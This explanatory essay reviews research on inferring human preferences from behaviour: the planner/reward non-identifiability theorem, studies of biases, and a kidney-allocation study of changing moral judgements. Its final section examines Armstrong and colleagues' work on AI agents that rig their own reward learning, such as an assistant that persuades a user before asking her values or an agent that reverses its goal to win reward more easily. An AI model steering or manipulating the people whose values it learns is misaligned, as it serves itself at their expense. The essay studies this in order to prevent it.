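Favoring simpler explanations also does little to distinguish a reward function from its negative. For any planner p, define −p as the planner that treats each reward function as if it were its negative. Then −p applied to −R gives the same policy as p applied to R, and adding two minus signs turns a program for one pair into a program for the other. Omar's behavior can be described as trying to eat well and sometimes failing, or as trying to eat badly and sometimes failing, and the two descriptions are about equally long.

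These inequalities hold in any programming language, but the constants depend on the language and can be arbitrarily large. Someone could design a language in which the true pair has a program one character long. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore restrict the argument to "reasonable" languages, in which the added instructions are short, but they leave it to intuition how short the instructions must be. Under the usual simplicity prior, each additional bit of program halves an explanation's probability, so two pairs of "comparable" complexity are comparably probable only if the constants amount to a few bits. If Omar's twin needed ten more bits than Omar, the twin would be about a thousand times less probable.

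The last step of the argument is a conjecture that any pair we would accept as reasonable is more complex than the degenerate ones. Armstrong and Mindermann support it informally. A reasonable planner has to contain much detail about biases. In one experiment, for example, the last digits of people's social security numbers influenced how much they would pay for goods, an effect that seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. People also disagree, both between and within cultures, about what counts as a mistake, and they sometimes change their minds when they hear an argument. A reasonable pair therefore contains information about whoever is judging, in addition to the information in the policy. Philosophers and economists have also long looked for a simple rule for inferring preferences from behaviour, and nobody has found one.

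The conjecture could be false if the brain contains something like a reward function and a planner. The shortest description of Omar's behaviour might then include both, which would make the true pair about as simple as the degenerate ones. But simplicity still wouldn't single out the true pair. That is a problem for someone who wants to help Omar, though not for someone who only wants to predict what he will eat, since all the pairs make the same prediction.

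Other measures of simplicity have similar problems. Counting a program's running time as well as its length does not penalise the indifferent planner, which takes no longer to run than the policy. Requiring the planner and the reward function to be about equally complex excludes all three degenerate pairs but allows mixtures of them, such as a planner that is indifferent at lunch and greedy at dinner.

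### Behaviour that changes

The theorem is about a single policy. It also has a consequence for people whose behaviour changes over time, which Armstrong and Mindermann do not state but which follows directly. Suppose that Omar has fruit after lunch on Monday and cake after lunch on Tuesday, and that nothing else about the two lunches differs. Four explanations fit, and they give a helper different advice about Wednesday:

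| Explanation | Monday | Tuesday | What to offer on Wednesday |
|---|---|---|---|
| He always prefers fruit, and his planner changes | Chooses well | Chooses badly | Fruit |
| He always prefers cake, and his planner changes | Chooses badly | Chooses well | Cake |
| He always chooses well, and his reward function changes | Prefers fruit | Prefers cake | Cake, if the new taste lasts |
| Neither changes, and he likes cake after a day of fruit | Chooses well | Chooses well | Depends on what he likes after a day of cake |

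The same constructions work for any sequence of policies π₁, π₂, ..., π_T. An observer can pick any fixed reward function and say that in period t the planner returned πₜ whatever the reward function. He can also keep the greedy planner and say that in period t the reward function gave 1 to whatever πₜ prescribes. Or he can combine the sequence into one history-dependent policy that follows πₜ after t − 1 periods. The model allows this because a situation can include everything that happened before. The original theorem applies to this single policy, so a fixed planner with a fixed reward function will fit it.

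In these terms, Ana's planner changed when she read about the polluted bay, and her reward function changed when she stopped liking fish. Offering her certified fish distinguished the two cases only because we had assumed a lot about her planner. If her planner made her accept any dish that came with a certificate, she would take certified fish whether or not she liked fish. Frick, Iijima and Strzalecki's test also depends on an assumption about the planner, that people update their estimates rationally.

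Armstrong and Mindermann discuss one kind of change, in which an AI system alters someone's behaviour through manipulative advertising or, in extreme cases, drugs or brain surgery. The new behaviour is compatible with saying that the person is still rational and now wants something new, and also with saying that she wants what she always wanted but no longer acts on it. They say the system has *overridden* her reward function if it puts her in a situation where her behaviour leads to high regret by that function. Whether an advertisement informed her or overrode her preferences therefore depends on which pair of planner and reward function the observer has already chosen.

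### Normative assumptions

To choose between pairs, an observer needs what Armstrong and Mindermann call *normative assumptions*. These are identifying assumptions about which reward functions are likely, or about what counts as approximately rational behaviour. They compare the problem to David Hume's point that nobody can derive what ought to be from what is without an additional premise. It also has a statistical form. The probability of a policy given a reward function is

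P(π | R) = Σ P(π | R, p) · P(p),

where the sum runs over all planners. An observer who has no view about which planners are likely cannot compute it, and so cannot use Bayes's rule to learn about R. "Omar chooses better at lunch than when he is tired" is a normative assumption, and with it his policy suggests that he prefers fruit.

The AI researcher Paul Christiano had described the same difficulty in 2015 in *The easy goal inference problem is still hard*. He imagines an observer with unlimited computing power and a table of what a person would do after any sequence of observations. The observer has to find any reasonable approximation to what the person wants. He calls this the easy version because it removes all the problems of limited data, but he considers it wide open.

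Christiano's main argument is that predicting a person's behaviour accurately does not reveal which actions were mistakes. Researchers usually improve a model by making it predict better, but a perfect prediction includes all of the person's mistakes, so a machine that acted on it would do only as well as the person. To do better, the machine also needs a model of those mistakes. Christiano accepts that simple error models work in narrow domains where people are nearly rational, such as driving from one place to another, but he doubts that they will work for designing a city or running a company.

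### Agreement between people

One objection to the theorem is that people infer each other's preferences all the time and often agree on what they are. Armstrong and Mindermann answer that the theorem applies to human observers too, so people must share normative assumptions. If so, a machine could use the same assumptions.

Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, built a model along these lines that infers a person's utilities, beliefs and biases together from a few choices. It allows for one bias, *hyperbolic discounting*, in which an outcome at a delay of d counts for 1/(1 + kd) of its full value. With d in days and k = 1, $100 now beats $110 tomorrow, which counts as $55. But $110 in 31 days beats $100 in 30 days, by about $3.44 to $3.23. The model allows for both naive and sophisticated choice.

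The choices take place on a small map with a vegetarian café, a noodle shop and two branches of a doughnut store. In one example, a diner heads for the café but goes into a doughnut store on the way. In another, he takes a longer route to the café that avoids the doughnuts. The model starts with equal probability for every value of the utilities, beliefs, discount rates and noise within set limits, then calculates how well many combinations of these values explain the route.

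In the most striking test, a diner ate at the doughnut store on two occasions and took the long route to the café on a third. A model without the bias concluded that he preferred doughnuts and treated the third trip as noise. Evans and colleagues' model gave a probability of 0.59 that he preferred the café. Of 50 people who saw the same three trips, 54% agreed. This is weak evidence of a shared judgement, since the confidence interval the paper gives, 47% to 61%, includes an even split. (For 50 people giving one answer each, it should be about twice as wide.)

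People also offered competing explanations when they did not know what the diner believed. Some thought he had walked towards the noodle shop without knowing it was closed, or had not known that the nearer doughnut store was open. Both the model and the participants rated false beliefs and simple preferences above temptation as explanations. The model can represent this disagreement as a set of probabilities, whereas a single answer would hide it.

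Its results still depend on the list of possible biases and on the probabilities it starts with. The model also keeps utilities fixed across the three trips, so if the diner had lost his taste for doughnuts before the trip to the café, it would have had to attribute the change to temptation, false belief or noise. Evans and colleagues judge the model by whether it agrees with people, so it can be no better than people's normative assumptions. They list finding another standard as a priority for later work.

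### Speech, brain data and tasks with known goals

Asking Omar what he wants does not solve the problem, because his answer is also behaviour, and the policy already includes his answer to every question. If he says that he prefers fruit, he may be reporting his preference, deceiving himself or trying to sound healthy. Treating his answers as sincere and well informed is a normative assumption about the planner, though often a reasonable one.

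Evidence from inside the brain can add to what behaviour shows, because two people with the same policy can arrive at it in different ways. Armstrong and Mindermann give the example of Alice, who holds a very strong poker hand against Bob. Bob can win only with one particular pair of cards, but he has been betting confidently. Alice calls his bet. She may want his money and have calculated that he probably has a weaker hand. Or she may want to flatter him by letting him win, and have concluded from his confidence that he has the stronger one. An observer could tell which by reading the program she follows. The program for winning money estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls if it is above a half, while the program for flattering Bob estimates it from his behaviour and calls if it is below a half.

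This works only if the parts of the program represent what their labels suggest. A brain has no labels, so a neuroscientist would need a rule to decide which activity represents a preference and which represents an estimate. Such a rule goes beyond the policy, and it would exclude the indifferent planner if the brain visibly used something like a reward. But a pattern of activity that rises when Omar eats cake could represent liking, craving or guilt, and the neuroscientist would have to decide which of these to count as his preference.

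An observer can also learn about the planner from tasks with known goals. If he knows what someone wants in one task, he can see what mistakes the person makes and allow for them in another. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) tested this in simulation in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*. They created twelve artificial demonstrators who moved around 14-by-14 grids with seven rewarded or penalised squares. Some planned perfectly, and others were short-sighted, discounted hyperbolically, or over- or underestimated the risk of slipping. Half of the twelve also chose noisily. The researchers then trained a neural network to learn each demonstrator's planner and rewards from 8,000 examples.

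Every version assumed that a demonstrator plans in the same way on similar grids. That is not enough, because a planner that seeks out the worst squares, with all the rewards reversed, still fits. One version therefore received the true rewards for 7,000 of the examples and had to infer the rest. Another received none, but began as a network trained to imitate perfect planning and adjusted from there. Shah and colleagues scored each method by how much true reward a perfect planner would collect if it used the inferred rewards:

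| Method | Share of the maximum reward, average of 12 demonstrators |
|---|---|
| Assume perfect planning | 67.0% |
| Assume noisy but otherwise rational planning | 79.7% |
| Learn the planner, with 7,000 known rewards | 89.5% |
| Learn the planner, starting from perfect planning | 86.4% |
| Learn the planner with neither aid | 2.6% |

The last row is what the theorem would lead us to expect, and it also supports Christiano's point about accuracy. When the demonstrator planned perfectly, the network with neither aid predicted 72.4% of moves on new grids, compared with 63.6% for the network that started from perfect planning. But the rewards inferred by the first network were nearly worthless, while those inferred by the second were worth 88.5% of the maximum.

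Shah and colleagues were cautious about the benefits of learning biases, because neural networks plan imprecisely. With an exact planner in place of the network, the rewards inferred for the perfect demonstrator earned 98.1%. But in their results, this objection applies only to demonstrators without noise. Over all twelve demonstrators, the exact planner averaged only 71.9%. A greater limitation is that the demonstrators were simulated, so the researchers could look up the true rewards. With real people, they would have to assume what someone wants in the tasks with "known" goals.

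Tennis is one of the better cases for such an assumption. Rawat and Rust describe a 2025 study that inferred professional players' beliefs about how serve direction affects their chance of winning. The researchers took the reward as known, 1 for winning a game and 0 for losing it, and restricted the form the beliefs could take. They attributed poor choices of serve to distorted beliefs. If a player also enjoyed hitting spectacular serves, the method would wrongly attribute some of the resulting choices to false beliefs.

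### Methods from 2025 and 2026

Most current methods do the opposite and assume the beliefs in order to infer the rewards. *Rational expectations* is the assumption that people's beliefs about the consequences of their actions are correct. Rawat and Rust point out that even methods that never model these beliefs explicitly depend on it. But if the story about the bay was false and the risk is still 0.04, an analyst who assumes that Ana's beliefs are correct will conclude that safe fish is now worth only 1.67 to her, when it is still worth 10.

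Even when the beliefs are settled, researchers have to fix part of the reward function in advance. A 2026 study of people reading serial fiction, for example, sets the reward for giving up at zero. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) allows a wider class of such restrictions but still needs one. If the restriction is wrong, the model can fit the behaviour perfectly and still mispredict what people would do in new circumstances.

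Some researchers model the planner in more detail. *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* (2025) tries to infer biases in what people attend to when they plan. It makes an assumption about how attention shapes people's plans instead of assuming that they plan with an accurate picture of the task. A known bias can even help an observer infer rewards. In an example from *Human irrationality* (2021), a rational person stays away from a hole whichever of two rewards is larger, so her choice reveals nothing about them. An optimist risks the hole to reach the larger reward, so an observer who knows she is an optimist can tell which it is. Rawat and Rust report that there is still relatively little work on inferring the rewards of people with limited rationality, or on whether their mistakes come from poor planning or from false beliefs.

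*Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) studies a person who has a fixed reward function but is still learning how to act on it. Earlier methods that allowed for mistakes generally assumed that the person's policy stayed the same. The paper's first model assumes only *no regret*, meaning that the person's average loss compared with the best policy shrinks towards zero. An observer can then learn which action is best almost as fast as the person does, by guessing that it is the person's latest action, but cannot learn how much better it is than the others. For example, someone who orders fish every week from the start has no regret whether fish is far better than everything else or all dishes are equally good.

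In the second model, the person follows the logit rule using estimates that gradually approach the true rewards. The observer can now recover differences in reward from how often the person takes each action, if he knows how noisy the choices are. If Ana orders fish 73% of the time and the divisor in the logit rule is 2, he calculates a difference of 2 × log(0.73/0.27), or about 2, which is the true difference.

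The method assumes the reward function stays fixed. Suppose Ana orders fish 73% of the time for a year, then loses her taste for it and orders it 5% of the time for another year. Over both years she orders fish 39% of the time, and the formula gives 2 × log(0.39/0.61), or about −0.9. An observer would conclude that she slightly prefers chicken, but she preferred fish by 2 in the first year and chicken by 6 in the second.

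### When a partial answer is enough

A helper may not need to know the whole reward function. If he only has to choose between fruit and cake for Omar, he just needs to know which one Omar prefers. Rawat and Rust also cite proofs that some predictions about how people would respond to new circumstances are the same for every reward function that fits the data. But those proofs assume a rational planner. If the planner can be anything, an observer who knows only how Omar behaves now cannot predict how Omar would behave if he made fewer mistakes.

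We can answer simple questions with a weak assumption about the planner. For example, we could assume that Omar picks the dessert he prefers more than half of the time, which rules out the anti-greedy planner. If he has fruit on 70% of days, then he prefers fruit, and we do not need to know why he sometimes has cake.

But we cannot use the same assumption to tell whether his taste has changed. Suppose Omar had fruit on 70% of days from January to June and on 40% of days from July to December. If we apply the assumption to each half of the year, we infer that he preferred fruit through June and cake afterwards. If we apply it to the whole year, in which he had fruit on 55% of days, we infer that he preferred fruit throughout and made more mistakes after June. To choose between these answers, we have to assume something about how long his taste stays the same.

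## Moral judgements that change between sessions: a kidney allocation study

When Omar ate fruit less often in the second half of the year, we couldn't tell whether his taste had changed or he was making more mistakes. Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) faced the same problem with moral judgements in *Moral Change or Noise*. They asked people which of two hypothetical patients should get the only available kidney, and repeated some of the questions up to ten times over about a week. Researchers have proposed training AI systems on answers like these to help allocate organs in line with people's values, but they usually collect the answers only once.

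### The patients and the sessions

Each patient had eight features: the number of child dependents, the years of life a transplant would add, daily alcoholic drinks before diagnosis, past violent crimes, obesity, the hours the patient could work after the transplant, years on the waiting list and the chance of rejecting the kidney. A session took about 22 minutes and contained 60 comparisons. Most comparisons used patients with random features, but six cases came up twice in every session. The repeats listed the features in a new order and sometimes swapped the patients' sides so that participants would not recognise them.

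These six cases ranged from easy to hard. In one easy case, the first patient had waited seven years rather than one, had two children rather than none and no violent crimes rather than two, and was better on four other features. The second patient's only advantage was gaining 15 years of life rather than 10. In one hard case, each patient was better on four features. For example, one had waited longer and had no violent crimes, while the other had more children and would gain more years of life.

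Of the 1,410 people who took part, 1,227 passed the attention checks. Keswani and colleagues analysed the 404 who gave valid answers in at least three sessions, including 132 who completed all five. Their answers may be steadier than those of the other participants. *Preference Stability and Choice Consistency in Discrete Choice Experiments* (2016) reports that people who chose to retake a survey had been more consistent the first time.

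### Response stability and model stability

*Response stability* is the share of a person's answers to a repeated case that match her most common answer. If Petra sees a case ten times and chooses Patient A eight times, her response stability is 8/10 = 0.8, and the remaining 0.2 is her response instability. The lowest possible stability is 0.5, but someone who answered by tossing a coin would average about 0.62 over ten answers, because one patient usually gets more of the tosses.

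*Model stability* measures whether a person seems to weigh the features in the same way in two sessions. Keswani and colleagues fitted a logistic model to each session's 60 answers. In its simplest form, such a model is

ln( P(A) / P(B) ) = β₁(A₁ − B₁) + ... + β₈(A₈ − B₈),

where A₁ and B₁ are the two patients' values on the first feature and β₁ is the weight the person gives it. They then used the models from two sessions to predict choices in 10,000 random comparisons, and calculated

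model stability = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

Suppose Petra's two models agree on 80% of the comparisons. If each picks Patient A half the time, they would agree on 50% by chance, so her model stability is (0.8 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.6.

### How much the answers changed

Average response instability ranged from about 6% to 20% and was higher for the harder cases. An earlier project by several of the same researchers, with fewer than 50 participants in each study, found that people changed 10% to 18% of their answers to controversial cases. The larger study confirms the earlier estimate and adds the fitted models and a test of how well AI systems predict the answers.

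An instability of 20% is higher than it sounds. Petra departs from her usual answer 20% of the time, which means that two of her ten answers picked at random differ 36% of the time. Someone who answered by tossing a coin would have an instability of only about 38% on average.

Models fitted to different sessions agreed less the further apart in time the sessions were. The correlation was weak (−0.12) but very unlikely to be due to chance.

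Keswani and colleagues then divided the participants at the median of each measure, which gave four groups:

| | Stable models | Unstable models |
|---|---|---|
| Stable answers | 147 people | 49 people |
| Unstable answers | 55 people | 153 people |

To test the consequences for AI, Keswani and colleagues trained a neural network on 80% of each participant's answers and used it to predict the rest. Its error rate for people who were unstable on both measures was 16 percentage points higher than for people who were stable on both, and 11 points higher than for people who were stable on only one. They also trained GPT-2, an early language model, on everyone's answers together. GPT-2 made more errors than the first model in every group, and its error rates for people who were stable on both measures and people who were unstable on both differed by 5 points.

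The error rate also rose with time. According to a regression in the paper's appendix, a network trained on the first session alone would be wrong about 27% of the time for a doubly unstable person ten questions later, and about 31% of the time 200 questions later. For a doubly stable person, the rate would rise from about 15% to 17%.

### What a person with fixed preferences would show

Prediction errors would be higher for unstable participants even if nobody's preferences had changed. If Petra's preferences are fixed but she randomly picks the patient she doesn't prefer one time in five, even a perfect model of her preferences will mispredict 20% of her answers. As in the experiments where noisy ratings looked like an effect of choosing, we need to know how large the difference would be if preferences were fixed.

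The paper contains no such baseline for model stability. Its formula corrects for the agreement expected if two models chose at random, but not for the error in estimating eight weights from 60 noisy answers. To estimate that error, suppose that Ines never changes her preferences and follows the logit rule. Suppose also that the scaled feature differences between patients are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, and that her eight weights form a vector of length 3. She then picks the patient she ranks lower in about 16% of comparisons.

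Each session's estimate points in a slightly wrong direction. By the standard large-sample formula, the expected squared error perpendicular to Ines's true weights is 7/(60 × 0.115), or about 1.0, where 7 is the number of perpendicular directions and 0.115 is the average of P(A) × P(B). The cosine of the angle between two sessions' estimates is then about 9/(9 + 1.0) = 0.90, which makes the angle about 26°. Two models that far apart disagree on 26/180 of comparisons, or about 14%. Her model stability would be about 0.71, even though her preferences are the same in both sessions.

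If her weights were half as large, she would pick the patient she ranks lower 27% of the time. Her models would disagree on about 22% of comparisons, which gives a model stability of 0.56. Both estimates of stability are probably too high, because the formula overestimates it for samples this small and 12 of the 60 answers concern only six cases.

Noise therefore lowers both kinds of stability together, which could explain much of their 0.65 correlation and why most participants were either stable on both measures or unstable on both. Dividing people at the median also puts about half of them in an "unstable" group, however steady they are.

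Keswani and colleagues argue that response instability is not just random noise, because it was higher when a case was difficult for the person, when she used more features and when she took longer to answer. But they define a difficult case as one where the fitted model gives the two patients similar scores, and under the logit rule, even a person with fixed preferences reverses her answers more often in such cases. She picks the lower-scoring patient 12% of the time when the scores differ by 2, and 38% when they differ by 0.5. The number of features is also doubtful evidence, because a model fitted to noisy answers will give some weight to features the person ignores.

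The trends over time are better evidence of change. If Ines were equally noisy in every session, her models would agree as well after a week as after two days, and a network trained on her first session would not get worse at predicting later ones. Growing carelessness could also make predictions worse, but researchers could check for it by comparing pairs of sessions. The fourth and fifth sessions should agree better than the first and fifth if preferences drift, and worse if people only become more careless.

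Researchers can also compare the weights while allowing the amount of noise to differ between sessions. In a logit model, more noise shrinks all the weights by the same factor, whereas a change in priorities alters their ratios. Liebe used this approach in a repeated survey about wind power, in which respondents repeated only 59% of their choices. The weights still differed after correcting for noise, but willingness to pay, which depends on the ratios, differed significantly for only one attribute. Counting changed answers would have suggested a much larger change in priorities.

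### Fewer factors, or more random choices

Keswani and colleagues propose different mechanisms for different groups. People with stable answers seemed to rely on fewer features as the sessions went on. The researchers measured this with *entropy*, −Σ s·ln s, where s is each feature's share of the total importance in the fitted model. Entropy is 0 if one feature has all the importance, 0.69 if two share it equally and 2.08 if all eight do. Entropy fell over the sessions in both groups with stable answers (correlations of −0.23 and −0.19), while the share of the most important feature rose.

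This could be a *legitimate* change, which Keswani and colleagues think an AI system should take into account, or an *arbitrary* one, which it should ignore. Their examples of legitimate changes are judgements that develop with exposure and reflection, and the adoption of new values. Arbitrary changes have causes such as tiredness, lapses of attention and cognitive biases. A participant might stop considering obesity because she has decided that it is unfair to count it, or because she wants to finish the survey, and the fitted weights would be the same in both cases.

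One result weakly supports the second explanation. After the fifth session, participants rated how much each feature had influenced them. These ratings differed most from the fitted models in the groups with stable answers, probably because those participants named features they hardly used. Perhaps they still thought those features mattered. But the difference between groups was only borderline significant (p = 0.05), and two other comparisons of what people reported with what they chose found no significant difference. Entropy could also have fallen because people answered less erratically with practice.

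People with unstable answers but stable models used many features throughout, with no significant trend in entropy. Keswani and colleagues conclude that these people's preferences changed little. Ines most resembles this group. When someone weighs many features, the effects of those features often nearly cancel, so a little noise can reverse the answer. Keswani and colleagues also suggest that these people may not have formed settled preferences yet, or may prefer to think each case through afresh.

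For the doubly unstable group, the paper suggests either large changes in the importance of features or more random choices. The evidence for large changes is that a measure called *model shift* rose steeply over the sessions, with a correlation of 0.74. But model shift is a running total of the squared differences in feature importances between consecutive sessions, so it can never fall. Suppose that estimation error alone produces a squared difference of 0.05 every time. The total is then 0.05 after the second session, 0.10 after the third and 0.20 after the fifth, even though the true importances haven't changed. Comparing each session with the first would avoid this problem, because the difference would keep growing only if the importances really drifted. The doubly unstable group also answered faster than the people with unstable answers and stable models, which fits the explanation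 of more random choices.

### Two answers in the same session

The repeats within a session could separate some of these explanations. Suppose that two people each answer one case twice in five sessions:

| | Session 1 | Session 2 | Session 3 | Session 4 | Session 5 | Response stability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bea | A, A | A, A | A, A | B, B | B, B | 0.6 |
| Leo | A, B | B, A | A, A | A, B | B, A | 0.6 |

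Bea seems to have changed her mind after the third session, while Leo seems to have answered erratically throughout. They have the same response stability because that measure doesn't depend on when they gave each answer.

Birnbaum (2021), in *Testing Transitivity of Preference in Individuals*, turns this idea into a method. The identifying assumption is that a person's true preference stays the same during a short session, so that any reversal within it is an error. If she makes an error with probability e each time, independently, two answers differ when exactly one of them is an error, which has probability

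r = 2e(1 − e).

If 18% of pairs of answers within a session differ, the error rate e is 0.1. Between sessions, answers can also differ because the true preference changed. If that happens with probability c, answers from different sessions differ with probability r + c(1 − 2r), where r is the reversal rate within a session. With r = 0.18, a reversal rate of about 24% between sessions would mean that true preferences had changed in 10% of cases. Without the repeats within sessions, the researcher could explain the same 24% as error alone, with an e of about 0.14.

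Birnbaum used repeats of this kind to study choices between gambles. Twenty-two people answered every question twice in each of 30 sessions, and 14 of them showed evidence that their true preferences changed. For 21 of the 22, reversals were more common between sessions that were further apart. Birnbaum and Wan (2020) show in *MARTER* that gradual drift in how a person evaluates gambles would produce this pattern.

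Keswani and colleagues collected nearly 10,000 such pairs of answers within sessions, but their paper combines them with the repeats across sessions. They have published the data, so other researchers could still separate the two.

Even then, the comparison would only separate errors that last a moment from influences that last a whole session. If Bea was tired during the fourth and fifth sessions and looked only at life expectancy, she might give the same answer twice in each session. The method would then count this as a change in her true preference, although the change would be arbitrary by Keswani and colleagues' definition. If participants recognised a case and repeated their answer from 15 minutes earlier, the method would also underestimate their errors and overestimate the change between sessions.

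### Asking people why they changed

Keswani and colleagues conclude that it is hard to tell what caused a person's choices to change, even with data from several sessions, because the data do not include the person's reasons. They call this a "fundamental limitation of choice-based preference learning". Giving more weight to recent answers would suit a person whose moral view had developed, but not one who had become tired.

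People's reasons can provide information that their choices alone do not. *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making* (Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues, 2025) reports interviews in which 20 people explained their choices between kidney patients. While explaining, four changed their minds about whether a feature was relevant. One had said that working hours should not matter, then realised that they could indicate a patient's quality of life after the transplant. This looks like a change in belief about what working hours indicate. The participant's derived preference between patients may have changed while the value they placed on quality of life stayed the same.

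Reasons can also reveal a fixed rule behind answers that seem inconsistent. One participant ignored a two-year difference in waiting time as too small to matter, and cared whether a patient had children but not how many. Another gave waiting time more weight when the patients were similar in other ways. Half of the 20 participants used thresholds or other rules that a simple weighted sum does not capture. If a researcher fits a weighted sum to such a participant's answers, the weights will depend partly on which comparisons came up in that session. The participant's model stability will then be low even if she applies her rule perfectly.

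Some participants said they needed more information about the patients. If a participant guesses the missing details differently on different days, she will give different answers to the same case. Her answers change because her beliefs about the patients have changed, though a researcher who records only the answers might call this noise.

A researcher who relies on stated reasons has to assume that those reasons led to the person's judgement, but the experiment with switched jams showed that people will give reasons for choices they never made. Explaining a judgement can also change it. Two of the interviewed participants revised their view of whether dependents mattered when the interviewer asked for their reasons. To measure this effect, researchers could ask a random half of the participants for reasons in every session and the other half only after the last session, then compare how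 often each group's answers changed.

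## When an AI system can steer what it learns about a person's values

Two of the kidney participants changed their minds when an interviewer asked for their reasons, although the interviewers had nothing to gain from it. An AI system that acts on a person's preferences while still learning them may benefit from such a change, because some preferences are easier to satisfy than others. In *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020) worked out when such a system can increase its reward by steering what it learns, and which conditions on the learning would prevent this.

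### A child who asks for career advice

In their main example, a child asks one parent whether to become a banker or a doctor and treats the answer as final. The child represents an AI agent, and the parents represent the people who tell it what to aim for. It is easier to do well as a banker, so the agent gets a reward of 10 if it ends up with the banker reward function and 1 if it ends up with the doctor one.

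An *environment* μ specifies what each parent would say if asked. A *history* h is the record of what the agent did and observed. A learning process gives each reward function R a probability after each history. Armstrong and colleagues call the process *uninfluenceable* if some fact about the environment settles which reward function is correct, or how probable each one is, and the agent only learns about the environment:

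P(R | h) = Σ P(R | μ) · P(μ | h),

where the sum runs over all environments. The agent's actions affect what evidence it sees, but they don't affect P(R | μ).

The process is *unriggable* if the agent's choice of policy doesn't affect the expected reward function (the average of the possible reward functions, weighted by their probabilities), and *riggable* otherwise. An unriggable estimate has the martingale property that Frick, Iijima and Strzalecki used to test whether people are learning about fixed tastes.

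The same child can fall under any of these headings, depending on what it expects its parents to say:

| What the child expects | Mother says "banker" | Father says "banker" | The learning is |
|---|---|---|---|
| The parents agree, and either answer is equally likely | 0.5 | 0.5 | Uninfluenceable |
| All four combinations of answers are equally likely | 0.5 | 0.5 | Unriggable but influenceable |
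| The mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor" | 1 | 0 | Riggable |

If the parents agree, asking either of them reveals a fact. If all four combinations of answers are equally likely, the child cannot make "banker" more likely by choosing whom to ask, but there is no fact for it to discover. In an environment where the mother would say "banker" and the father "doctor", the child becomes certain of banking if it asks the mother and certain of medicine if it asks the father, so both would have to be the correct career in that environment.

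If the child knows that its parents disagree, it chooses its career by choosing which parent to ask. Suppose asking the mother loses it 1 point under both reward functions. Both then rate asking her as the worse action, but the child still asks her, because it ends up with 10 − 1 = 9 points instead of the 1 point it would get by asking the father. Armstrong and colleagues prove that an agent with an unriggable learning process never sacrifices reward with certainty in this way, and that every riggable process would lead to such a sacrifice under some relabelling of the reward functions.

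### Changing a goal and discovering one

Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable. The converse is false, as the second row of the table shows, but Armstrong and colleagues prove that for any unriggable process, there is an uninfluenceable one with the same expected reward function after every history. The uninfluenceable process may need a different set of environments, but every observation has the same probability under this set as under the original.

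The blog post *Why unriggable almost implies uninfluenceable* illustrates the theorem with a ghost that has already decided which career is right and speaks through whichever parent the child asks. The child hears "banker" half of the time from either parent, as it did when all four combinations were equally likely, but the answer now reveals the ghost's earlier decision. The two processes behave differently if the child gets more information. If it reads in the mother's diary that she favours banking, the original process becomes riggable, because the child can make "banker" more likely by asking her. Reading the ghost's diary instead changes what the child expects from both parents equally.

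Unriggable learning can still go badly wrong. In another example from Armstrong and colleagues, a coin toss decides whether an agent plays white or black at chess, and the agent is rewarded if its own side wins. Before the toss, it can choose instead to be rewarded if the other side wins. Either way, the chance that it will be rewarded for a white win is one half, so the process is unriggable. But the agent does better by reversing its goal, because losing at chess is much easier than winning.

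The theorem implies that this reversal can also be described as learning. Suppose a hidden fact determines which colour ought to win, and the agent's action before the toss affects how the coin lands. If white ought to win, the coin gives the agent white when it does nothing and black when it acts. Every history has the same probability as before, and the agent still acts and then loses deliberately. But on this description its goal never changed, and acting only put it on the side that ought to lose. It is impossible to tell from the agent's actions and observations which description is right.

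### The cost of steering in a small simulation

Armstrong and colleagues also trained agents on a 4-by-3 grid. Money lies one square north of the start and gives a reward of 10 under the banker reward function. A stethoscope lies one square south and gives a reward of 1 under the doctor reward function. The father is one square to the west and the mother two squares to the east, and every move reduces the reward by 0.1. An agent that has asked neither parent gives each career a probability of one half.

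They compared this standard agent with a *counterfactual* agent, which takes the correct career to be whatever the mother would say if asked:

| Expected answers | What the standard agent does | Value by its own estimate | Value by the mother's answer | Counterfactual agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mother "banker", father "doctor" | Visits the mother, then takes the money | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both "doctor" | Takes the money without asking | 4.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
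| All four combinations equally likely | Asks the father and follows his answer | 5.2 | 2.45 | 5.0 |

In the first row, the standard agent wastes four moves asking a question whose answer it can already predict, because only a real answer changes its reward function. In the second, it avoids the question for the same reason. Until it asks, it can count the money at half its value under the banker reward function. In the third, it asks the father because he is nearer. His answer counts as wrong half the time only because the researchers chose the mother's answer as the standard.

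### Persuading first and asking afterwards

Parents' answers are a simple stand-in for a person's values. Suppose an assistant is planning a holiday for Maya, who values either mountains or museums. The assistant gives each possibility a probability of 0.5. It is better at planning mountain holidays, so a mountain holiday is worth 10 to someone who values mountains, while a museum holiday is worth 6 to someone who values museums. The wrong kind of holiday is worth 0.

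If the assistant asks Maya and she answers truthfully, its probability that she values mountains is equally likely to move to 1 or 0, so its expected estimate stays at 0.5. It then plans the right holiday, which is worth 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 6 = 8 on average.

The assistant could instead spend a week praising the mountains before it asks. Suppose this always makes Maya answer "mountains", whatever she valued at the start. A learner that ignores the persuasion moves its estimate to 1. It has a reason to rig its estimate this way, because its expected reward is then 10 instead of 8.

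A learner that allows for the persuasion knows that Maya would have given this answer in either case. By Bayes's rule,

P(mountains | her answer) = (0.5 × 1) / (0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 1) = 0.5.

The system has learned nothing from her answer, so the best it can do is plan a mountain holiday worth 5 on average. It therefore does better by asking her without persuading her first, which is the behaviour unriggable learning is meant to produce.

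But this calculation holds only if the persuasion changed Maya's answer but not her values. If it changed her values too, the correct estimate for the present Maya is 1, and the careful learner is wrong to stay at 0.5. Let c be the probability that a week of praise turns someone who values museums into someone who values mountains. The correct estimate for the present Maya is then 0.5 + 0.5c. Since she answers "mountains" whatever c is, the learner cannot estimate c from her answer.

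If 0.5 was the right initial probability, the answers rule out the explanation that the praise only helped people discover fixed tastes. Under that explanation, half of the people like Maya would have answered "museums".

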